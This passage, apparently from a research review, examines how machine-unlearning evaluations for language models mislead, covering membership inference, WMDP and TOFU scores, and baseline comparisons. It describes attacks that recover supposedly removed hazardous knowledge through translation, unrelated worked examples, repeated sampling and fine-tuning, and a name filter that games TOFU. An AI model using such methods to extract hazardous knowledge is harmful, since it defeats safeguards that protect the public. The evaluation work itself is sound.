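Population and per-example attacks also give different results on language models. When Hayes and colleagues ran both on a language model, the population attack suggested that the model had forgotten the examples, while U-LiRA, the per-example attack, usually detected that it had trained on them. Language benchmarks such as WMDP and TOFU have further weaknesses, because a model can fail a question for many reasons other than lacking the knowledge.

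### Planted examples in PaLM 2

To keep the computation for U-LiRA manageable, Hayes and colleagues planted their own examples by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, plus 300 examples they had written. A hundred of these were strings of random letters and digits. Another hundred were questions about private information, such as Jane Doe's salary, with answers that revealed it. The rest were harmless questions with false or malicious answers, such as that the moon is a mix of cheddar cheese and cardboard. After 15 passes over the data, the model could complete every planted example from its prompt.

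They then tried to unlearn one group at a time with two simple methods, gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. They used 20 models trained with the planted examples and 20 trained without. Half of each kind served as shadow models, and the attack targeted the other half.

On the private information and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. The population attack was far less accurate, so a tester who relied on it could have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Two passes of fine-tuning hid the random strings well, but further passes exposed them again, and after ten the attack was as accurate as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to over-unlearning, in which the loss on a string can become so high that the attack can identify the string.

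To keep the loss from rising too high, one version of gradient ascent stopped training on a string once the model's loss on it exceeded the average for models that had never trained on it. The loss on many strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

A successful U-LiRA attack shows only that the model's loss on an example is higher or lower than that of a model that never trained on it. The attacked model may still be unable to state Jane Doe's salary. Sentences repeated 15 times in fine-tuning are also unlike hazardous knowledge, which a model picks up from many documents during its original training. But the experiment does establish that a population attack can be as misleading about text as about photographs.

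*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that existing membership inference attacks are poor at telling a language model's training texts from other texts. A tester should therefore run the attack on the original model first, because if it fails there, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting.

A retrained model is an even better control, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one into their benchmark, which asks methods to unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Their attack gives each text a score based on the model's loss. They summarise its success as an AUC, the probability that a random text from the forget set looks more like training data than a random text the model never saw. Guessing gives 0.5. They then compute

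$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.9 scores 0.8 and one with 0.1 scores −0.8. Both models fail, because the loss on forgotten text can be too low or too high. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Most reduced the model's recall of the texts to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage on this measure. Even that result may overstate forgetting, because this measure also relies on a population attack.

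### Wrong answers and missing answers

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which avoids the problems of membership inference but creates others. To fail a question, a model only has to rank a wrong letter above the right one at one position in its output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model could fail every question this way and still hold the answers in its internal activations.

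Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested whether models that answer incorrectly after unlearning still have the knowledge. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the retain set. The table gives their results on WMDP's biology questions. The last two columns show results with whichever rephrasing, translation or set of worked examples raised the overall score most.

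| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered | Best altered prompt: all questions | Best altered prompt: when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | – | – |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 68.9% | 25.4% | 33.3% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | – | – |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 30.4% |

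All four unlearned models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because they often gave no answer. Dividing the first column of results by the second gives the share of questions a model answered. After LLMU, Zephyr answered about 27% of the questions and was as accurate on those as the original model. Llama answered only about 5% after LLMU, or some 60 questions, so its 59.4% accuracy on them is an imprecise estimate. The questions a model still answers may also be the ones the unlearning missed, so its accuracy on them may not hold for the rest. RMU did better, since Llama's accuracy after RMU was close to guessing even on the questions it answered.

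Doshi and Stickland chose their models in a way that made missing answers more likely. They usually tuned each method until the model scored below 20%. Since guessing earns 25%, this favours models that don't answer. The exception was Zephyr with RMU, for which they used the version Li and colleagues had released with WMDP. That model had scored 31.2% under the benchmark's own rule, which always takes the most likely of the four letters, but it scored 14.6% under Doshi and Stickland's rule and a slightly different prompt.

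Reporting how often a model answers, alongside its accuracy when it does, would remove much of this confusion. Benchmarks could also let the model decline openly. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a Zephyr model unlearned by negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the forget text becomes less likely. The model scored about 26% on the biology questions, which looks like ignorance. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90% of the time. The model was therefore generally avoiding the four original options, and its 26% score was little evidence of what it knew.

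Testers also need to ask questions in more than one format. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from Lynch and others. An earlier team had trained a model on sentence completions to make it forget the Harry Potter books, but it still accurately answered multiple-choice questions about them.

### Rephrased and translated questions

If unlearning works like a filter that reacts to certain wording, rewording a question should get past it. Doshi and Stickland replaced technical terms with everyday words, turned questions into poems, added filler text and translated the questions into other languages, a test they took from Lynch and others. They also put five answered questions on an unrelated subject, such as law or elementary mathematics, before the biology question.

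Translating the biology questions into Hindi raised Llama's score after LLMU from 3.0% to 37.4%. The score rose mainly because the model answered about 77% of the questions, up from about 5%. Its accuracy when it answered fell from 59.4% to 48.6%, but 48.6% on nearly a thousand questions is still far above guessing, so the model must have kept a good deal of biology knowledge that its English score didn't reflect.

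Most of the other gains on WMDP are weaker evidence. Doshi and Stickland report an increase of up to 1,750%, which is the rise in Llama's cybersecurity score after LLMU, from 1.0% to 17.8%, when they translated the questions into Farsi. The higher score is still below the 25% expected from guessing. They tested eight combinations of two models, two unlearning methods and two WMDP subjects. The best altered prompt raised the score above 25% in only three of them, and in two of those it stayed below 30%. Picking the best of many prompts also favours lucky results.

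The gains were larger when the target for removal was all of biology, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Scores on MMLU's biology subjects rose from 7–14% to 26–40%. Further training on ordinary web text restored much more of the lost performance than any change of prompt.

Evaluators should also test the original model on the altered questions. A model that scores 71% in English would probably score lower in Hindi even without unlearning, so an unlearned model's Hindi score should be compared with the original model's Hindi score. A low score on a translated question may only mean that the model is weak in that language.

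### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% used one set of questions to measure forgetting and another to measure what the model kept. A method can score well on both by learning to tell the two sets apart, but real questions aren't divided this way.

On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues joined two questions into one prompt, one about an invented author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model made up an answer about the first author and named the second correctly. Two unlearning methods that had looked good when the questions came separately did worse on the joint prompt. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, did not flag the joint prompt,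 and the model named both authors. Results for gradient ascent changed less, though the model trained with it had remembered less to begin with.

In their experiment on WMDP, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's biology texts. They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the new option might have been right. The original Zephyr model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy dropped by 28% across MMLU, to near the level of guessing. With an added form of adversarial training meant to make RMU more robust, the model did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

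The altered questions show that, after RMU, one word from the forbidden subject can disrupt a model's answers on other subjects. RMU's MMLU average had suggested almost no damage outside virology and computer security. Language models are often sensitive to small changes in a question, but Thaker and colleagues ruled out that explanation by giving the same altered questions to the original model.

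They also showed that a program that removes no knowledge from the model can get a nearly perfect score on TOFU. The program searches each question and answer for the full name of an author the model is meant to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. The one question it missed contained only a surname.

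A filter for WMDP was harder to build. Thaker and colleagues first trained a classifier on WMDP's forget texts, but it couldn't recognise the test questions at all, probably because research papers look different from multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions. Zephyr with the filter scored 31.7% in biology and 39.8% in cybersecurity on the other half. RMU did about as well in biology and clearly better in cybersecurity, at 28.2%. The filter preserved virology much better than RMU did, at 49.4% against 25.9%.

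The evaluation software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the subjects of the harmless questions often contained the word "college". ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that incidental cue. Without the line, it was right only 37% of the time.

A filter can be a useful safeguard when people can reach a model only through its owner's servers. But if a filter and an unlearning method get the same score, the score can't be evidence that the weights have changed in the right way. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back some questions in formats that developers have not seen, and that researchers state what access they assume an attacker has.

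### One answer or many

Language benchmarks usually collect one answer per question with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots normally choose each token at random according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens appear, and the top-p setting limits the choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p.

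Sampling can recover an answer that greedy decoding never produces. Unlearning may leave the first token of a forgotten answer slightly less probable than an alternative, so greedy decoding always selects the alternative. If sampling selects the original token, the model may then generate the rest of the answer with high probability.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this with a quantity called leak@k. Let $S_1, \dots, S_k$ be scores between 0 and 1 for how much each of $k$ answers to the same question reveals. Then

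$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big]$$

If an answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ answers leaks. To estimate it, they generated $n = 200$ answers to each question and counted the number $c$ that leaked:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no leak. If one of 200 answers leaks, leak@1 is 0.5%, but leak@128 is 64%.

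The next table gives Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU for a Llama model with one billion parameters, at a temperature of 1 and with no restriction on tokens. An answer counted as a leak if a separate language model judged that it implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set.

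| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

NPO leaked on 74.5% of questions in 128 attempts, but the retrained model, which never trained on the forgotten authors, also "leaked" on 62.2%. Those answers must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge, and one in 200 is enough to produce a figure of that size. Most of NPO's 74.5% could have the same explanation.

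The excess over the retrained model is better evidence than the raw figures. For NPO, it grows from under 4 percentage points with one answer to 12 with 128 answers, and for gradient difference it grows from 9 to 21. Repeated sampling therefore exposes information that a single answer doesn't, but much less than the raw figures suggest. RULE and BLUR-NPO fall below the retrained model, which counts as over-unlearning if the aim is to imitate retraining, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge might want a figure as low as RULE's.

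A question based on MUSE's news articles illustrates the same problem. The correct answer is 669, the number of the bus route that will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. Several unlearned models that did not give this answer under greedy decoding produced it at least once in 64 attempts, which Reisizadeh and colleagues count as failed unlearning. The retrained model also produced it.

A control is even more necessary with multiple-choice questions, because someone who picks one of four letters at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. RMU's leak@k on WMDP's biology questions rose with the number of attempts, but a model that knew nothing could show a similar rise. RMU's free-form answers, graded by another language model, also leaked more when the sampling was more random. This is somewhat better evidence that the model retained knowledge, because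 free-form answers are harder to guess.

Sampling settings have a large effect on leakage. On TOFU, raising the temperature hardly mattered as long as top-p stayed at 0.2, but raising top-p to 1 increased leakage even at a low temperature. A company that serves a model can fix these settings and limit repeated questions, but it can't control what people do with downloaded weights. An attacker also has to work out which of 128 answers is correct, which is easy for a bus route but may be very hard for a step in producing a pathogen.

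### Broken text

A model can get a leakage score of zero by answering with gibberish. The NPO version of Zephyr did this when Reisizadeh and colleagues asked it to answer WMDP's biology questions in its own words. They recognised the result as over-forgetting, but leakage scores alone would have made the method look perfect.

When asked about an author who was not in its training data, the retrained model on TOFU gave a fluent, wrong answer, as a model without the knowledge normally would. Gibberish is instead a sign that an unlearning method has interfered with the model, and it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

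General tests catch some of the damage, including perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Doshi and Stickland measured a perplexity of 7.90 on web text for the original Zephyr and 8.49 after RMU had unlearned WMDP. After LLMU it was about 30,000, and after LLMU had unlearned all of biology it was over two billion. Llama's perplexity rose only from 13.6 to 25.7 after LLMU on WMDP, but unlearning the biology subset lowered its MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2%. LLMU's effect on forgetting is therefore hard to separate from its effect on everything else.

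Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, show how badly a collapse in general performance can distort a comparison of methods. They made 234 unlearned versions of models that answer questions about pictures, using six methods at three learning rates. In the 170 versions that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, lower accuracy on the forget set generally meant a closer match with a model trained only on the retain set. In the others, which had collapsed, accuracy on the forget set ranked the methods in the opposite order. A tester should therefore set a minimum level of general performance before comparing forget scores. Reading what the model writes about harmless topics close to the forbidden one also helps, since damage there may hardly affect an average over all subjects.

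### Tests that supply the answer

The weaknesses described so far mostly make forgetting look more complete than it is. A recovery test can also make it look less complete, by giving the model the information the test is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, where they found that attacks that fine-tune the unlearned model or alter its input can inject new information into it.

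The risk that a test supplies the text it is meant to recover is clearest with soft prompts. A soft prompt replaces the words of an ordinary prompt with vectors, which a tester feeds directly into the model and adjusts by gradient descent until the model produces a chosen text. In a model with seven billion parameters, ten such vectors typically contain about 40,000 adjustable numbers, which may be enough to encode a short passage. If the model then recites a forgotten paragraph, the paragraph may have come from the vectors, and the same procedure might work for a paragraph the model had never read.

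Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model. Doshi and Stickland's prompts do well by that standard, because five questions about law contain no virology and a Hindi translation adds nothing to the English. A soft prompt fitted to the answer does badly. It would be fairer to fit the prompt to some forgotten facts and test it on others, because it could then help only if the model still held the tested facts.

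A tester can also run the attack on a model that never had the information. If the attack extracts the text from that model just as easily, its success on the unlearned model isn't evidence that the knowledge remains. When no such model exists, the tester can invent facts of the same kind and length and see whether the attack elicits those. Fine-tuning attacks need the same comparison because a model can learn new facts during the attack.

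Feng and colleagues' other principle is that evaluations should reflect how people will use the model, because they found that standard evaluations gave different results for different tasks. Suppose a method blocks multiple-choice answers about a pathogen but lets the model accurately summarise a paper on it. What the developer was trying to prevent determines whether that counts as success.

### Controls in recent evaluations

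Some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 include these controls. Before scoring any method, Khan and colleagues confirm that the original model memorised the forget set, since a model can't forget what it never learned. One existing benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, failed this check under their training procedure. They also look for duplicates. MMBench, a popular set of questions about pictures, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well, and the model continues to be trained on them.

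Khan and colleagues also checked the scoring program and the training code. A lenient scorer hid most of the difference between models that had memorised the questions and models that had not. Two realistic coding mistakes, one of which was training for one pass instead of several, removed the difference, though the program still appeared to finish normally.

They then compared every unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the retain set. In another experiment, they shuffled the order of the answer options during training and tested whether forgotten answers came back when they reordered the options again. The unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 6% for the reference model. The comparison makes this result much stronger evidence than the 25% alone. By contrast, the results of their population-style membership attack were not reliably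 related to how closely a model matched the reference.

Another improvement is to report several kinds of test together. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) evaluate methods with leak@k, a membership inference attack and a relearning test, as well as the usual scores. A method that passes one test by producing gibberish or avoiding a format is less likely to pass all of them. But these practices are not yet standard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), which surveys work up to the middle of that year, concludes that protocols based on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE measure suppression well but can't certify removal. It also notes that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts.

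The best control, a retrained model, is available mainly for information that researchers added themselves. TOFU has one because it tests facts about fictitious authors, which every model learned in fine-tuning. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that TOFU's forgetting score therefore applies only to models first fine-tuned on its data. WMDP has no retrained model because it tests knowledge from the original training. A tester can still compare the unlearned model with the original on every altered question, count missing answers and try the attack on invented facts. These checks don't show what a Zephyr without the hazardous knowledge would have scored. The chance score of 25% is only an estimate of that, since someone who knows ordinary biology can often rule out a wrong option.

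## How newer methods compare with simple baselines

Papers that introduce an unlearning method usually include a table in which it beats several older methods. This comparison is good evidence only if the older methods were well tuned, and for image classifiers they often were not. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Unlearn* that researchers compared most new methods with the same three baselines (fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent and random labels) and tended to leave methods at their default settings. When they tuned all methods equally, fine-tuning matched a retrained model's accuracy about as well as any newer method did. Gradient ascent matched it less well than the original model did before unlearning.

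### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

Cadet and colleagues used five image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), objects in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and in a hundred (CIFAR-100), and faces in five age groups (UTKFace). They trained ResNet-18 networks on all five and small vision transformers on all but the faces, which gave nine settings. The forget set was always a random tenth of the training images. Besides the three baselines, they tested seven leading entries from the NeurIPS competition and eight methods from the literature, including SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SalUn. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

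For each method in each setting, they tried 300 combinations of hyperparameters, the choices an engineer makes before training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They kept the combination with the lowest value of

$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{retain}}| + |\Delta_{\text{forget}}| + |\Delta_{\text{validation}}|}{3} + |2m - 1|$$

Each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on one set of images. The validation set contains images from outside the training data. $m$ is the accuracy of a population attack, so the last term is zero when the attack does no better than guessing. The chosen combination was then run on ten original models with different random starting weights.

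One of their two main measures, retention deviation, adds up how far the unlearned model's accuracy departs from the retrained model's on three sets of images:

$$\text{RetDev} = \sum_{s} \left|\frac{\text{Acc}_s(\text{unlearned})}{\text{Acc}_s(\text{retrained})} - 1\right|, \qquad s \in \{\text{retain}, \text{forget}, \text{test}\}$$

A perfect match scores 0. The other measure is the success of the population attack. In each setting, methods with similar scores were grouped into best, average and worst. The methods were then ranked by how often they landed in the best group.

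Fine-tuning tied for first place on retention deviation, where it was in the best group in eight of the nine settings. On the population attack, it was in the best group in six. Cadet and colleagues rank that third, but five methods were ahead of it because tied methods share a rank. Gradient ascent never reached the best group on either measure. Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights based on their estimated importance to the retain set, failed to produce ten usable models in any of the nine settings.

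The differences are easiest to see on CIFAR-100, where a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly but only about half of new ones. The table shows some results for ResNet-18, with speed-up measured relative to retraining.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retention deviation | Attack accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | 73% | – |
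| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 49% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 0.05 | 50% | 5.2× |
| Convolution transpose | 99% | 53% | 53% | 0.07 | 49% | 11.8× |
| SCRUB | 97% | 50% | 53% | 0.15 | 51% | 3.8× |
| SalUn | 98% | 49% | 51% | 0.18 | 49% | 10.7× |
| NegGrad+ | 89% | 59% | 49% | 0.29 | 49% | 12.1× |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 1.61 | 55% | 40.0× |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 98% to 55%, the same as retraining, and did almost no harm to the network's performance elsewhere. SCRUB and SalUn both over-unlearned slightly. Gradient ascent made the attack much less successful, but only by ruining the classifier. Even in the settings where it produced usable models, its retention deviation was always higher than the original model's. A new method that beats gradient ascent may therefore have beaten a baseline that is worse than leaving the network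 alone. Cadet and colleagues recommend replacing it with NegGrad+, whose second term protects performance on the retain set.

Convolution transpose, the fifth-placed competition entry, is hardly more complicated than fine-tuning. It transposes the weights in the network's convolutional layers, which scrambles much of what they compute, and then trains on the retain set. On average, it ran more than ten times as fast as retraining. Only convolution transpose and Masked Small Gradients, the competition's runner-up, were among the best methods against the population attack in all nine settings. Masked Small Gradients compares the gradients for the retain and forget sets, resets the weights with the smallest combined gradients, and then also trains on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues describe most of the leading entries as an "erase" phase that disturbs the weights and a "repair"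 phase that usually consists of fine-tuning, so most of the methods that outperform fine-tuning also include it.

The ranking warrants caution. Two of the nine settings use MNIST, where there was almost nothing to unlearn because the original model already had a retention deviation of only 0.01 and the attack on it was right 51% of the time. The ranking also depends on how one counts. Masked Small Gradients tied for first place on both measures, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 it cut test accuracy to 38%. In every setting, some other method offered a better combination of the two measures.

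The tuning procedure selects hyperparameters by comparing each candidate with a retrained model, which an engineer who needs unlearning doesn't have. It also minimises nearly the same quantities that the benchmark uses to rank methods. The benchmark therefore shows how well fine-tuning can do with nearly ideal settings, and an engineer who has to guess them may get worse results.

### Why fine-tuning did badly in the competition

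In the NeurIPS competition, fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score of the methods Triantafillou and colleagues compared. Fine-tuned models were 8 percentage points more accurate than retrained models on the faces they were meant to forget. Yet Cadet and colleagues found that on UTKFace, which also involves estimating age from faces, fine-tuning the same type of network lowered accuracy on the forget set from 100% to 76%, one point above the accuracy of retrained models.

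The choice of metric explains only part of this. The competition's image-by-image score is stricter than a comparison of average accuracy, but fine-tuning did not match even the average accuracy, so it would have scored poorly on the simpler measure too.

A second explanation is that the competition's fine-tuning run was too short. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a single pass over the retain set at a fixed learning rate, after an original training run of 30 passes. On UTKFace, fine-tuning took about a sixth of the time of retraining, which corresponds to eight or nine passes. The organisers did tune methods from the literature, usually by trying 27 hyperparameter combinations and choosing the one with the best final score. The competition entries had an even greater advantage, because their designers spent weeks improving them against the same score.

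The tuning of NegGrad+ gives some reason to doubt that a slightly longer run would have helped. The best settings put a weight of 0.99999 on the retain set and 0.00001 on the forget set, with one pass and the same learning rate as the fine-tuning baseline. These settings are very close to fine-tuning, and one pass did better than two or three, though the search did not include eight or nine.

The time limit can't be the reason. Entrants had eight hours to run their method on 512 models, and the resulting 56 seconds or so per model was roughly a fifth of the retraining time. A single pass took about a thirtieth of the retraining time. The fine-tuning runs in *Deep Unlearn* would mostly have fitted within the limit too, since they took 12% to 23% of the retraining time on ResNet-18.

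The data probably made a difference too. The forget set was a random sample of images on UTKFace, but in the competition it contained every training photograph of certain people, all from two of the ten age groups. The original classifier was right about 96.4% of the test images, while retrained models were right about only 85.6% of the forget set, which suggests that those faces were unusually hard to classify without training on the same people. Fine-tuning may take longer to erase what a network learned about a person from several photographs than what it learned from one.

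The rankings of more elaborate methods also change with the data. Triantafillou and colleagues tested the leading methods on a set of handwritten characters, adjusted to resemble the face data in size and structure. None of the 27 combinations of settings they tried worked well for the winning entry, and random labels, an older baseline, beat some of the top entries. An entry that resets 99% of the weights before retraining them did best without any new tuning. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, the competition winner came fourth on retention deviation, well behind fine-tuning, and fifth on the population attack, slightly behind fine-tuning.

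Whether fine-tuning is hard to beat therefore depends on the measure. No method in *Deep Unlearn* matched a retrained model's average accuracy more consistently than fine-tuning. Several did better against a population attack, though on CIFAR-100 the good methods differed by only a percentage point or two. Every alternative beat fine-tuning on the competition's image-by-image score, but that test used a short fine-tuning run that nobody reported tuning.

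Cadet and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair image-by-image test. They retuned the best-performing methods on CIFAR-10 and then attacked them with U-LiRA. They single out convolution transpose and Masked Small Gradients as resistant to the attack, but don't say the same of fine-tuning. This fits their suggestion that fine-tuning is more exposed because it neither targets the forget set nor disturbs the weights first. However, they chose the forget sets at random, so the result doesn't show that convolution transpose or Masked Small Gradients would protect highly memorised images.

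### Gradient ascent and knowledge editing in language models

Gradient ascent is no better as a baseline for language models when the target is knowledge from pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text. The clearest evidence comes from *Editing as Unlearning*, which compared it with other unlearning methods and with knowledge editing, a set of techniques for changing particular facts in a model, such as who a country's president is. Li and colleagues used editing for unlearning by replacing the correct answer with a refusal such as "I don't know".

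The experiments covered two kinds of knowledge in two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The first was real-world facts learned in pretraining, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the forget set contained 40 of these. The second was the contents of invented sales and employment contracts, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. The forget set contained 20 questions about these contracts.

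They measured the share of the words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Writing $R_f$ for this share on the forget set and $R_r$ for the share on the retain set, they combined the two as

$$\text{score} = 1 - R_f + R_r$$

The ideal score is 2. A model that forgets nothing scores about 1, as does one that can no longer answer anything. The table gives this score for their results in all four settings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. AlphaEdit changes weights only in directions meant to leave other knowledge unchanged, and WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory.

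| Method | Real facts, Llama 2 | Real facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama 2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

On real facts, gradient ascent reduced both shares to zero in both models, so the models could no longer answer ordinary questions either. On the contracts, it did nearly as well as gradient difference. A researcher who tests only facts added by fine-tuning could therefore conclude that gradient ascent is a reasonable baseline, and then find that it ruins a model when the target, like hazardous knowledge, was learned in pretraining.

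Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines, especially for knowledge from pretraining. The results for Llama 2 support this, but on Mistral, gradient difference scored higher than either editing method in the table. Gradient difference was also the only method to score above 1.3 in every setting. Even on Llama 2, it nearly caught up with AlphaEdit when the forget set grew to 80 facts, scoring 1.596 to AlphaEdit's 1.636.

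Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, show that results can depend heavily on how a method is applied. Both left Llama 2 unable to answer questions when they edited the 40 facts one at a time. In the test with 80 facts, Li and colleagues merged the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal as its target. ROME then scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632. Merging works because many questions can share the same refusal, whereas an ordinary edit needs a different answer for each fact.

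The comparison isn't entirely even, because gradient difference trains on a retain set that the editing methods do not use. The editing and unlearning methods also came from different software packages, so one group may have had better settings. Editing gave clearly better refusals, which matters for ordinary users. Gradient difference sometimes answered with irrelevant facts, while WISE usually refused sensibly, and 20 human raters judged WISE's answers the most trustworthy.

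However, a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Rephrasing the questions about real facts raised the share of the correct answer that models gave from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference and from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit. Because WISE keeps its edits in a side memory, someone with access to the weights may also be able to bypass them.

### Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO

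NPO is among the best-known attempts to improve on gradient ascent. For a forgotten answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $\rho$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the answer, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(w) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the update of gradient ascent, multiplied by

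$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start, ρ is 1 and so is this factor, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. Suppose each token of a twenty-token answer then becomes ten times less likely, so that ρ falls to $10^{-20}$. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 0.02, and the updates for that answer have almost stopped, whereas gradient ascent would still apply them at full strength.

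SimNPO is a later variant that drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for the length of the answer. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_w(y \mid x)$ its probability under the current model and γ a constant, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(w) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\,p_w(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

The updates now slow down when the answer's tokens are unlikely on average, regardless of the probability the original model gave them. Answer length therefore affects the updates less.

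These losses fix an obvious defect of gradient ascent, but gradient difference is the fairer baseline. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods, all tuned by the same procedure. They tuned the learning rate first, then the weight on forgetting or retaining, and took the remaining settings from OpenUnlearning (Dorna and others, 2025), a common benchmark for many methods and metrics. They tuned on one topic and one model, then reused the settings elsewhere.

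The SUITE benchmark tests whether models can forget four narrow topics, such as the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, while remembering related ones. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has direct questions, reverse questions that give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions that require a chain of reasoning. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of the many versions of these questions. Other questions test what the model should still remember, from other flights of the same shuttle to general knowledge.

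The table shows the results when Peleg and colleagues unlearned the four topics one after another in two models with about three billion parameters. It gives the share of forget facts that a model still revealed, the share of retain questions it answered correctly, and the share of its answers to forget questions that were gibberish. PDU automatically adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining. JensUn trains a model to refuse, using a loss that has an upper limit, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version of JensUn.

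| Method | Llama: still known | Llama: retained | Llama: gibberish | Ministral: still known | Ministral: retained | Ministral: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 53.2% | 0.4% | 88% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 6% | 39.9% | 94.1% |
| NPO | 29% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 36% | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| PDU | 33% | 51.8% | 79.6% | 15% | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| JensUn | 14% | 50.0% | 77.2% | 4% | 47.9% | 73.2% |
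| JensUn++ | 3% | 51.6% | 0.0% | 3% | 50.1% | 0.0% |

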